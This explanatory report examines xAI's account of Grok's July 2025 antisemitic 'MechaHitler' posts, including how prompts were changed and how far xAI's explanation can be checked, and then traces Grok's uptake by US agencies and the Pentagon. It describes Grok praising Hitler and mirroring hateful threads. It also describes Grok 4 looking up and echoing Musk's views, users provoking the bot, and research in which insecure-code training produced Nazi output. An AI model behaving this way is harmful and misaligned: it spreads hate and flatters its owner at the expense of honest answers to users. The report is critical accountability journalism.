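# xAI's explanation of Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and its offer of Grok to the US government

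## What Grok posted in July 2025 and how its instructions work

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It is available through an app, a website and X, the social network (formerly Twitter) that Musk bought in 2022 and merged with xAI in March 2025. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed a software update that had brought old instructions back into use. On 14 July it launched Grok for Government, a set of products for public agencies, and the Pentagon announced a contract with the company the same day. Lawmakers and campaign groups have since asked federal agencies to drop Grok. The strength of their case depends partly on whether xAI's account of the July failure is accurate and whether its fixes were adequate.

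SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that in October Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The company adopted the new name within days. It was still called xAI when it made the relevant promises, and that is the clearest name to use throughout.

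### Three layers of a chatbot

Most of the argument over the July 2025 posts is about which part of Grok went wrong. The most basic part is the underlying model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This was Grok 3 in early July 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Grok's training text included posts from X, which Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). To change the underlying model, a company has to train it further.

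A system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary sentences, that the software gives the model ahead of whatever the user writes. Developers use it to set tone, length, and the treatment of touchy subjects, and they can edit it in minutes. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

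The remaining layer is everything else the model receives with a request. On X, a user tags @grok under someone's post and asks, for example, "is this real?" The software behind the account (the @grok bot, not the Grok app) collects the question and the surrounding posts, sometimes adds search results, and puts the system prompt first. The model generates a reply from all of this, and the software posts it, often in under 450 characters.

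The middle layer, the system prompt, can change a model's answer without any retraining. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks whether a city's new bus lane is working. If the system prompt instructs the model to report published measurements and mention any gaps in them, it might answer that bus journeys are 8% shorter after three months and that figures for car traffic are not out yet. If the prompt instructs the same model to assume that official figures are spin and to be blunt, it might use the same 8% figure but answer that the city is boasting about it while drivers sit in traffic. If the question also appears below twenty furious posts about bus lanes, and the prompt calls for replies that match the mood of the thread, the third layer will make the answer angrier still.

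The New York Times tested Grok's answers under xAI's successive prompts. After xAI told Grok in early July 2025 to be "politically incorrect", its answer to a question about political violence since 2016 linked the left with more incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By 11 July, further updates had shifted rightward its answers to more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Prompts strongly affect a model's answers, but they work against what it learned in training, and the result is hard to predict from the wording alone.

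A system prompt influences a language model's output but doesn't determine it the way ordinary program code would. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt extra weight, but the model receives the prompt, the thread and the search results as text, and all of them shape its output.

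Search results alone can cause trouble, as happened with Grok 4 soon after its release. According to xAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the week before. Willison also noted that xAI fixed the problem by changing the system prompt. Developers often fix a fault in a different layer from the one where it arose, which is one reason a prompt fix alone is little evidence of where a problem started.

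### The May 2025 precedent

xAI made its main promises about system prompts two months before the July posts, after a different embarrassment. On 14 May 2025 the @grok bot began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. One user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply that never mentioned baseball. Another asked about a picture of a dog and got a long passage on farm killings, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts.

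The timing drew attention to Musk, who was born in South Africa and had often promoted the theory. A day earlier, he had shared a video of roadside crosses in a post that said each cross represented a murdered white farmer. When users asked the bot whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. Gizmodo described this sequence in *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* and said it suspected Musk of ordering a change, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that staff might have acted to please him.

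xAI's own explanation came on the evening of 15 May. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not say who, or what the added text was. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a botched experiment as live possibilities, and nothing xAI published at the time would rule any of them out.

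It was also the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior xAI engineer, said that a recent hire from OpenAI had made the change thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

This time, in addition to a reversal, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. To keep the first promise, xAI created the prompt repository, a public folder called "grok-prompts", which it describes as holding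 the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot.

Few competitors disclosed as much about their prompts as xAI did. In a 2025 comparison of the major developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found that Anthropic had been publishing the prompts of its consumer apps since August 2024, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both much larger than xAI, had published none for their frontier systems.

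The repository covers only Grok's prompt, a limit that was visible from the start. The Decoder pointed to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although by xAI's account the prompt had not changed. Something else must have changed the answers, perhaps additional training of the underlying model. When someone asked for openness about those other controls too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

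The repository is also limited to what staff choose to put there. In July 2025, Willison observed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated it by hand, so the published text could differ from what was running.

An incident in May was also an early warning that a loosely worded instruction can affect answers on unexpected subjects. On 15 May Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews and suggested that someone might have manipulated the figure for political ends. The Decoder offered a plausible explanation, which was that the unauthorised text reportedly instructed Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, and Grok applied this to the Holocaust as well as to South Africa. The evidence is thin because the only available copy of that text came from Grok, and chatbots don't reliably report their own instructions. But this kind of effect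 is familiar, and xAI had reason to worry about it before writing more instructions of the same type.

### 4 to 8 July 2025

Grok wrote the "MechaHitler" posts in July 2025, at a time when Musk was irritated with its politics. In June, Grok had written in a reply on X that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He announced that he would have Grok rewrite all human knowledge and delete the errors, and asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke does not exist.

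On Friday 4 July Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. As Ha (2025) noted in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, Musk did not say what had changed. The "improvement" could have been new training, a new prompt or both. By the time Ha's article appeared on Sunday 6 July, two days before the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok had already told one user that electing more Democrats would be detrimental and had repeated the trope of Jewish control of Hollywood in other replies.

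xAI added new lines to the public prompt over the same weekend, on Sunday according to NPR, though Hansen told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change came on Monday. The lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. This went much further than an earlier version, from around the time the repository opened, which had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media.

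The public prompt repository did some of what xAI had promised, since reporters could read the lines almost at once. The Verge covered them on 7 July in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, published on the morning of 8 July, treats the change as a rightward tilt and does not mention Hitler. Outsiders had noticed the change before the scandal and could object to it, though xAI had no obligation to listen.

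The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. They began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in that month's Texas floods "future fascists". The @grok bot attached this name to a woman in an unrelated screenshot and treated the surname as significant, as in an antisemitic meme. NPR traced what seems to be the video in the screenshot to TikTok in 2021. When a user then asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the "problem", the bot named Hitler. Asked why he would be effective, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps.

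By now many users were trying to provoke Grok. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and others got it to write violent sexual fantasies. The name "MechaHitler", from a video game in the Wolfenstein series, spread during the same hours, and a later Grok reply dismissed it as satire. Grok's posts in other languages also caused trouble. Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

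xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday. By the afternoon the bot had apparently stopped giving public text replies and was producing only images, and later those stopped too. In the evening the Grok account said that xAI was deleting the offending replies and had moved to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The last phrase describes a filter on the output, a control outside the system prompt altogether. The company did not answer questions from NPR or Czopek.

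The new line seemed the likely cause, including to the experts whom reporters consulted that week. Mahadevan said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. That explanation is reasonable, but the dates don't prove it. The line had been in place for a day or two before the worst posts, and Musk's unexplained improvement came earlier still. xAI then withdrew the line and silenced the bot on the same day, so nobody outside the company could see whether removing the line alone would have solved the problem. xAI later blamed other instructions, which had told the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

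### How a federal agency buys AI

The following week, xAI offered Grok to the US government, whose purchasing terms are easy to misread. A ceiling contract, such as the Pentagon's award to xAI of "up to $200 million", sets the most an agency may spend, and actual orders can come to far less. Agencies can also buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's common purchasing. The GSA schedule lists products whose sellers have already agreed prices and terms, so agencies can order them without negotiating from scratch, but a listing does not mean that any agency has placed an order. A OneGov agreement sets one price and one set of terms for all federal agencies, often at a steep discount. Each agency still decides whether to order, and must approve the product's security before staff can use it on government systems.

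## xAI's explanation and what outsiders could check

xAI explained the "MechaHitler" posts in a thread on Grok's own X account, late on the night of Friday 11 July 2025. The company apologised for "horrific behavior", blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot", and described the fault as independent of the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) has the central passages, and *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces nearly the whole text. Most of the account rests on records that only xAI holds, but outsiders could compare parts of it with the posts, the dates and the published prompts.

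### The technical account

According to xAI, the problem began at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July with an update to "upstream" code, which runs before the model and, among other things, assembles the text the @grok bot's model receives. The update added some deprecated instructions, which developers had retired but not removed, to the bot's prompt.

The appended instructions were eleven lines long. Several were routine: reply in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when guessing, and never promise users an action such as starting a thread. Others set the bot's character, which was to be "maximally based", internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without embarrassment, and "extremely skeptical", with no blind deference to mainstream authority or media.

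xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They looked for the lines responsible through ablations, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see which removal makes an effect go away. They blamed three lines, shortened here:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
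- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

xAI said these lines did damage in two ways. They made the bot put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values", so that some questions drew out unethical opinions. They also made it follow the earlier posts in a thread. If those posts were hateful, the bot reinforced the hatred when it should have refused to join in. xAI singled out the line about tone for this second effect.

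xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM Pacific time on 8 July, citing "increased abusive usage". That is 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update, which matches the "16 hrs" in the apology. The shutdown time also fits what reporters saw that afternoon, but only xAI can confirm when the update was made. According to xAI's own timeline, the bot kept running for at least three hours after staff first noticed the problem.

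xAI listed several fixes. It deleted the appended instructions and reorganised the surrounding code. It then replayed the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that the repaired bot no longer responded in the same way. It also added monitoring and new checks before release. Replaying the original threads is a sensible test, though it reveals little about threads that nobody has written yet. xAI published no results from the replays or the ablations, and it did not describe the new checks.

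The company also described its existing tests for changes to the bot, which included trying the bot's prompt against the range of personas found on X. It did not explain whether the 7 July update skipped these tests or passed them, and the two failures would need different fixes. After the "white genocide" episode in May, xAI had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. That rule might not catch a software update that inserts old text by accident.

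### Posts that nobody had provoked

The mirroring explanation fits some of the worst posts. A user's leading question prompted the answer that praised Hitler, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* acknowledges that users had steered the bot toward such praise.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) also provides broader evidence that the @grok bot copies people's tone. The study collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with the bot between March and early October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of the bot's replies, or 0.09%, and three people then read every flagged reply. Toxic replies were rarely unprompted and tended to follow a request to play a character, or a user's own swearing and aggressive slang.

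However, the detector found no "identity attacks" in a period that included 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst failures before they could collect them, so their rate is a lower bound. Deleting Nazi posts was right, but it also removed much of the evidence outsiders would need to test xAI's explanation.

The thread that started the scandal is harder to explain by mirroring. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reports that a user had posted a screenshot of a woman reacting to a sexist comment about women in the military. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok replied with the post about Cindy Steinberg, the Texas floods and her surname. In Mediaite's account, the exchange had not concerned Jews or the floods until Grok brought them up.

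Corrections did not reliably stop the antisemitic comments either. CBS News reported that users told Grok it had the wrong woman and seemed to be relying on far-right troll accounts. Grok replied several times that it had made a mistake, but then kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had only been mirroring users, it should have responded better to those who objected.

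Some other examples are less clear. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok used "88", a neo-Nazi code number, without prompting. But a user in the same thread had already asked for a joke about the Holocaust being "old news", so Grok could have copied that user's tone. The article also describes Grok bringing up Steinberg unprompted in other threads, which is better evidence against mirroring.

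xAI could reply that mirroring was only half of its explanation. A bot told to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence might volunteer a slur in a calm thread. That is possible, but it leaves open why this particular slur came out, since none of the eleven lines mentions Jews.

The update of 7 July also can't have caused Grok's earlier posts. Grok had repeated the trope about Jewish control of Hollywood by 6 July, and Daily Dot reported that users were sharing strange Grok posts from as early as 5 July. At most, the update made an existing tendency much worse.

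The word "deprecated" normally describes something that was once in use, but xAI did not say when the @grok bot had last used these lines. If the bot had used them for weeks without praising Hitler, then something newer must have contributed in July. The obvious candidates are the "politically incorrect" line that xAI added that weekend and the unexplained improvement that Musk announced on 4 July. Ablation would not rule this out. When an effect needs two factors, removing either one makes it disappear, so an experimenter who tests only one may mistake it for the whole cause.

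xAI did not mention the "politically incorrect" line in its technical account, although it had withdrawn the line on 8 July. A week later it went back to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers again, so it presumably did not think the line dangerous by itself.

### Whether the underlying model played a part

xAI and Musk pointed to different causes over five days. In its first statement, on 8 July, xAI wrote that X's users helped it to update the model "where training could be improved". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning an update that had made the prompt worse, and said it had let people manipulate the bot. Both of Musk's remarks fit with the apology.

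Musk's post of 12 July is harder to reconcile with it. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post, in which Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had worked on the system prompt for several hours, but that "too much garbage" was getting in through the foundation model, meaning the underlying model. He expected the next foundation model, which he called V7, to be much better.

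xAI's apology and Musk's post are compatible if xAI meant only that the model had not changed on the night of 7 July, since new instructions can set off a fault already in the model. The antisemitic material must have come from the training text, the thread or the search results. Musk came close to admitting in his post that the training text mattered and that he could not fully make up for it by editing the prompt. His post contradicts the apology if the apology is read to mean that the underlying model was sound.

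xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July, so Musk may have been struggling with that model rather than the one behind the 8 July posts. If so, his remark is weaker evidence about those posts.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted the prompt explanation before xAI apologised. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. Companies that want to prevent racist output normally do so in training or with a separate hate-speech detector. He said relying on one line in a prompt would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He accepted that users can manipulate a chatbot but did not think this explained all the pro-Nazi posts. However, he was judging the "politically incorrect" line and had not yet seen the appended instructions.

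Cooper (2025), a journalist at The American Prospect, suggested why an instruction to offend might lead a model to produce Nazi content. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also began to praise Hitler and tell users to kill themselves. He argued that different kinds of bad behaviour are linked in the text a model learns from, so encouraging one kind can bring out the rest. The experiment shows how a model can produce Nazi content that nobody asked for, but the parallel with Grok is suggestive at best, because the researchers retrained their model, whereas xAI says it only changed instructions.

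xAI could have checked its explanation by giving the same three lines and threads to other companies' models, but it reported no such test. If those models had become rude but not antisemitic, much of the fault would lie in Grok's training.

### The line missing from the published prompts

xAI promised in the apology to publish the @grok bot's new system prompt. Publishing prompts was already its main remedy from May, so the July failure was a test of how well that remedy worked. Willison looked through the history of the prompt repository for the line about offending people who are politically correct, and found that xAI had never published it.

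The lines' absence from the repository does not prove that xAI's account was false. They would be missing if software added them after loading the prompt file, or if xAI had retired them before the repository opened in May. But someone who read every published change on 7 July would have had no warning about the text that xAI later blamed, and after the apology nobody could use the repository to confirm that the text had ever been in Grok's prompt.

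Willison called xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would keep the files current, but for outsiders to catch a fault like July's, xAI would have to publish the final text that reaches the model, including anything its software adds. xAI could do this without revealing users' posts.

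### Two faults in Grok 4

On 15 July xAI disclosed two problems with its new model, Grok 4. The model's search for a surname had led it to the "MechaHitler" meme. And when users asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and agree with them.

Outsiders had already found the second fault. AFP described a user who asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and saw it search Musk's posts before replying. Grok's output on the New York mayoral election included a statement that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". In AFP's own tests, Grok looked up Musk's views only on certain questions.

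xAI fixed both faults by editing the prompt, and Willison (2025) recorded the changes. One new line required that answers "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction. A version of the prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias that used it as a neutral baseline, also tells Grok to reject any vulgar earlier posts of its own that turn up in search results. Grok's public posts can become material for its later answers, so one bad day can affect the bot long after the original fault is gone.

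The repository worked well here, because xAI named the faults and published the edits where anyone could read them. The remedy was more doubtful. According to xAI, the model searched for Musk's opinions because of its own reasoning about whom it should agree with. The company left that reasoning in place and added an instruction against it. *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (Harwell, 2025) reports that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had predicted something similar, that the company would patch Grok and go on promoting it.

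### The New York Times test

Among outsiders, The New York Times made the best use of the published prompts. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. They repeated the questions with different past xAI system prompts placed before them, which let them estimate how much each prompt affected the answers.

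Small edits to Grok's prompt had large effects on its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives the example of a question about how many genders there are. Grok answered "potentially infinite" under the prompt of 8 July. The prompt of 11 July included an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and with it Grok answered two and called the other view "subjective fluff".

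By 11 July, some of Grok's answers had moved right and about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply left, and that xAI reversed this within days. xAI was therefore making substantial changes to Grok's politics in the same week that it was repairing the bot.

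The Times also tried a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. That is good evidence that xAI's prompts, and not just its training, produced much of the slant in the public version.

The Times's method was less useful for explaining the "MechaHitler" posts. It could show how xAI's published choices affected Grok's politics, but it could not recreate the conditions of 8 July. The lines xAI blamed were not in the repository, and the survey questions sent through the API did not follow an angry thread.

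### The repository after 2025

xAI kept publishing for some months. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly releasing full prompts. The repository then covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot, a feature that explains posts on X, and text that xAI inserts before requests sent through its API.

The updates appear to have stopped that same month. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company then called itself, listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025. That was one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of a new model. The company had updated other projects on GitHub as recently as 10 September 2026. The prompt repository had 66 open issues and 27 proposed edits waiting.

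The prompts are unlikely to have stayed the same. xAI had released further models by then, including Grok 4.3, and the first line of the published Grok 4 prompt identifies the model as Grok 4, so at least that line would need to change. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, published in April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. xAI had been ahead of most of its rivals in publishing prompts in 2025, but evidently no longer was.

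Even Anthropic's record is incomplete. In September, Willison asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Claude described blocks of instructions that the software adds depending on which features are switched on. Claude's account is weak evidence, but if it is correct, the published prompt omits them, the same kind of gap that hid the appended instructions in July 2025.

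Researchers can still observe what Grok does without seeing its prompts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 and from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 also adjusted its answers on gun control to match the user's views on abortion, which no other system in the study did. The author could not tell whether xAI had intended the change.

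According to the same study, Grok 3 is no longer available to query. Grok 3 was the underlying model in early July 2025. For a while after the apology, anyone with access to it could have added the eleven lines to a prompt and looked for the effect xAI described, but now only xAI could run that test.

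## The offer to government and how agencies took it up

xAI launched Grok for Government on Monday 14 July 2025, the first working day after its apology for the "MechaHitler" posts. By September 2026 the Pentagon had Grok in its targeting software and on a portal open to more than three million staff, and any civilian agency could order it for 42 cents.

### The launch pitch

xAI (2025) offered federal, state, local and national-security customers "a suite of frontier AI products". The suite included Grok 4, released five days earlier, and tools xAI already sold commercially, such as Deep Search for web research.

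Some of the offer was for government customers only. xAI promised certain customers custom models for national security and "critical science applications". It also promised made-to-order software for fields such as healthcare. xAI engineers with US security clearances would help agencies install and run these products. The company said its models would "soon" be available in classified settings, but gave no date.

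The rest of the pitch was patriotic. xAI wrote that Americans had led the world in every great technological innovation, and that it was the only company building on that legacy in the United States. This was an odd claim, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also American and all won the same kind of Pentagon contract that summer.

xAI did not mention the previous week's posts, the apology or the fixes. It had a reasonable argument available: by its own account the fault lay in code that fed the @grok bot on X, and agencies would be buying something else. The neutral answers that The New York Times got from a business version of Grok lend this some support. But an agency could rely on the argument only if it knew what instructions its own version received, and custom government models would presumably have prompts that xAI's repository did not cover.

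xAI may have been silent simply because it had been preparing its government business since before the posts. GSA employees met xAI representatives on 4 June, one source told FedScoop, and a service agreement on a reseller's website contained the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". xAI could still have postponed the launch or added a paragraph about the failure, but it did neither.

### The Pentagon award

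The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave xAI a contract with a ceiling of $200 million. The office made the first such award to OpenAI on 17 June and added Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July, each with the same ceiling, according to FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government*. It wanted the companies to develop "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. It said the workflows would cover a "variety of mission areas" but gave few other specifics, as Fortune (2025) noted. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said that using commercial products would speed up the military's adoption of AI.

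xAI seems to have joined the group late. A former Pentagon contracting official said its contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months, according to a September release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the following March, Warren (2026) cited an NBC News story from July 2025 that also relied on a former defence employee. The whole claim may therefore rest on one person.

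Warren asked whether Musk, who had recently worked for the administration and had access to sensitive contracting data, received undue consideration. A late start doesn't prove that he did, since xAI was the youngest of the four companies and had less of a record to show. But if the Pentagon added xAI at the last minute, it had less time to examine Grok than the other models, and Grok's worst public failure happened six days before the award.

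### How GSA dropped Grok and took it back

Adoption by civilian agencies went less smoothly. At launch, xAI announced that agencies could buy its products through the GSA schedule, where they were listed through Carahsoft, which resells technology to government. GSA programmers were discussing on GitHub how to add Grok to a test version of the agency's AI platform. FedScoop reported the discussions on 10 July, two days after the "MechaHitler" posts. The GitHub material disappeared from public view after FedScoop's reporters asked GSA about Grok.

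FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that by mid-August Carahsoft's website offered xAI's products only to state and local governments, although an archived copy showed an earlier federal offer. GSA had made government-wide deals with Anthropic and OpenAI but not with xAI. It had also just launched USAi, which gives federal employees access to several companies' models but not to Grok.

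Wired reported that GSA had planned an agreement with xAI like those with its rivals, and two unnamed sources said they believed the agency dropped it because of Grok's antisemitic output. GSA did not confirm the planned deal or the reason on the record. Its spokesperson said the agency was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

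Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, was more specific that month, saying his staff were still evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and would then take the results to a safety board. Unfinished tests would explain why USAi launched without Grok, but not why an existing federal listing disappeared. The Wired sources' account fits the timing better, but they said only that they believed it, and they may have inferred the reason from the dates. Musk had also clashed publicly with Trump that summer, which gave officials a different reason to avoid xAI.

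Later in August, Wired reported that the White House had instructed GSA to put Grok back on the schedule. If so, the pressure to restore Grok came from above the agency, and it is unclear how much the safety board's view affected the decision.

GSA announced a OneGov agreement with xAI on 25 September 2025. Agencies could buy access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per organisation until March 2027. The 18-month term was the longest of any OneGov AI deal up to then, and GSA described the price as the lowest. xAI also promised training and a team of engineers to help agencies use the models.

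The statements accompanying the deal were about speed and national leadership. Musk thanked Trump and said that xAI's AI "is now unlocked for every federal agency". Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, said that wide access to advanced models was essential to efficient, accountable government, and that GSA valued xAI as a partner. Neither mentioned the July posts. In the announcement, GSA did not say what its evaluation of Grok had found, although Whitman had publicly described the evaluation only weeks earlier.

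Sources told FedScoop in August that the cheap deals with Anthropic and OpenAI seemed designed to get agencies to authorise the products faster. xAI's price of 42 cents, which was plainly not meant to bring in revenue, would serve the same purpose. Authorisation was a hurdle for Grok. GSA offered subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, the government's standard security review for cloud services, as an upgrade, which implies that the basic offer did not meet that standard.

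### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

Within three months of the OneGov deal, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, made a larger commitment. In December 2025 it agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its new internal portal to commercial AI models, and aimed to do so in early 2026. Users would also get "real-time global insights" from X, according to the Pentagon's announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. That feature deserved more caution than the announcement showed, given what Grok had picked up from live posts and web searches in July.

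Grok needed a separate agreement for use on classified networks. On 19 February 2026, a source told Axios that xAI was the company that had accepted "all lawful use" of its model at any level of classification (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Four days later, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on those systems. Anthropic refused the same standard because it wanted contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore excluded Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", a designation that a federal judge ruled unlawful in August 2026.

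This dispute made Grok more valuable to the Pentagon for reasons unrelated to its behavior. Officials needed a possible replacement for Claude, and xAI was willing to accept their terms while Google and OpenAI were still negotiating. Axios reported doubts that Grok could fully take over Claude's work.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The group grew to eight when the Pentagon added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). SpaceX was on the list as xAI's new owner. In a July letter, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". Warren also asked how the language that xAI accepted in February differed from the May agreements.

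The clearest evidence of how the military uses Grok came from an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centres, and in June the Justice Department filed a brief defending the company. In a sworn statement included in the brief, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Grok was already part of Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme. He said Maven's software had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, and praised the efficiency gained from the "Grok Gov Model".

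*Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story on Space War, treats this as confirmation that the military used Grok in the strikes. The passages it quotes don't show what Grok contributed, and the government had acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in that war. The government was also arguing that shutting off the turbines would harm national security, so it had a reason to stress how much the military depended on Grok.

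Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, months later than planned and on the same day as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Department of War said that 1.7 million people had used the portal since its launch the previous December. The department cleared Grok for Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon suggested mundane uses, such as supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff. The August announcement lists Grok's features but does not mention live data from X, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon dropped that part of the plan.

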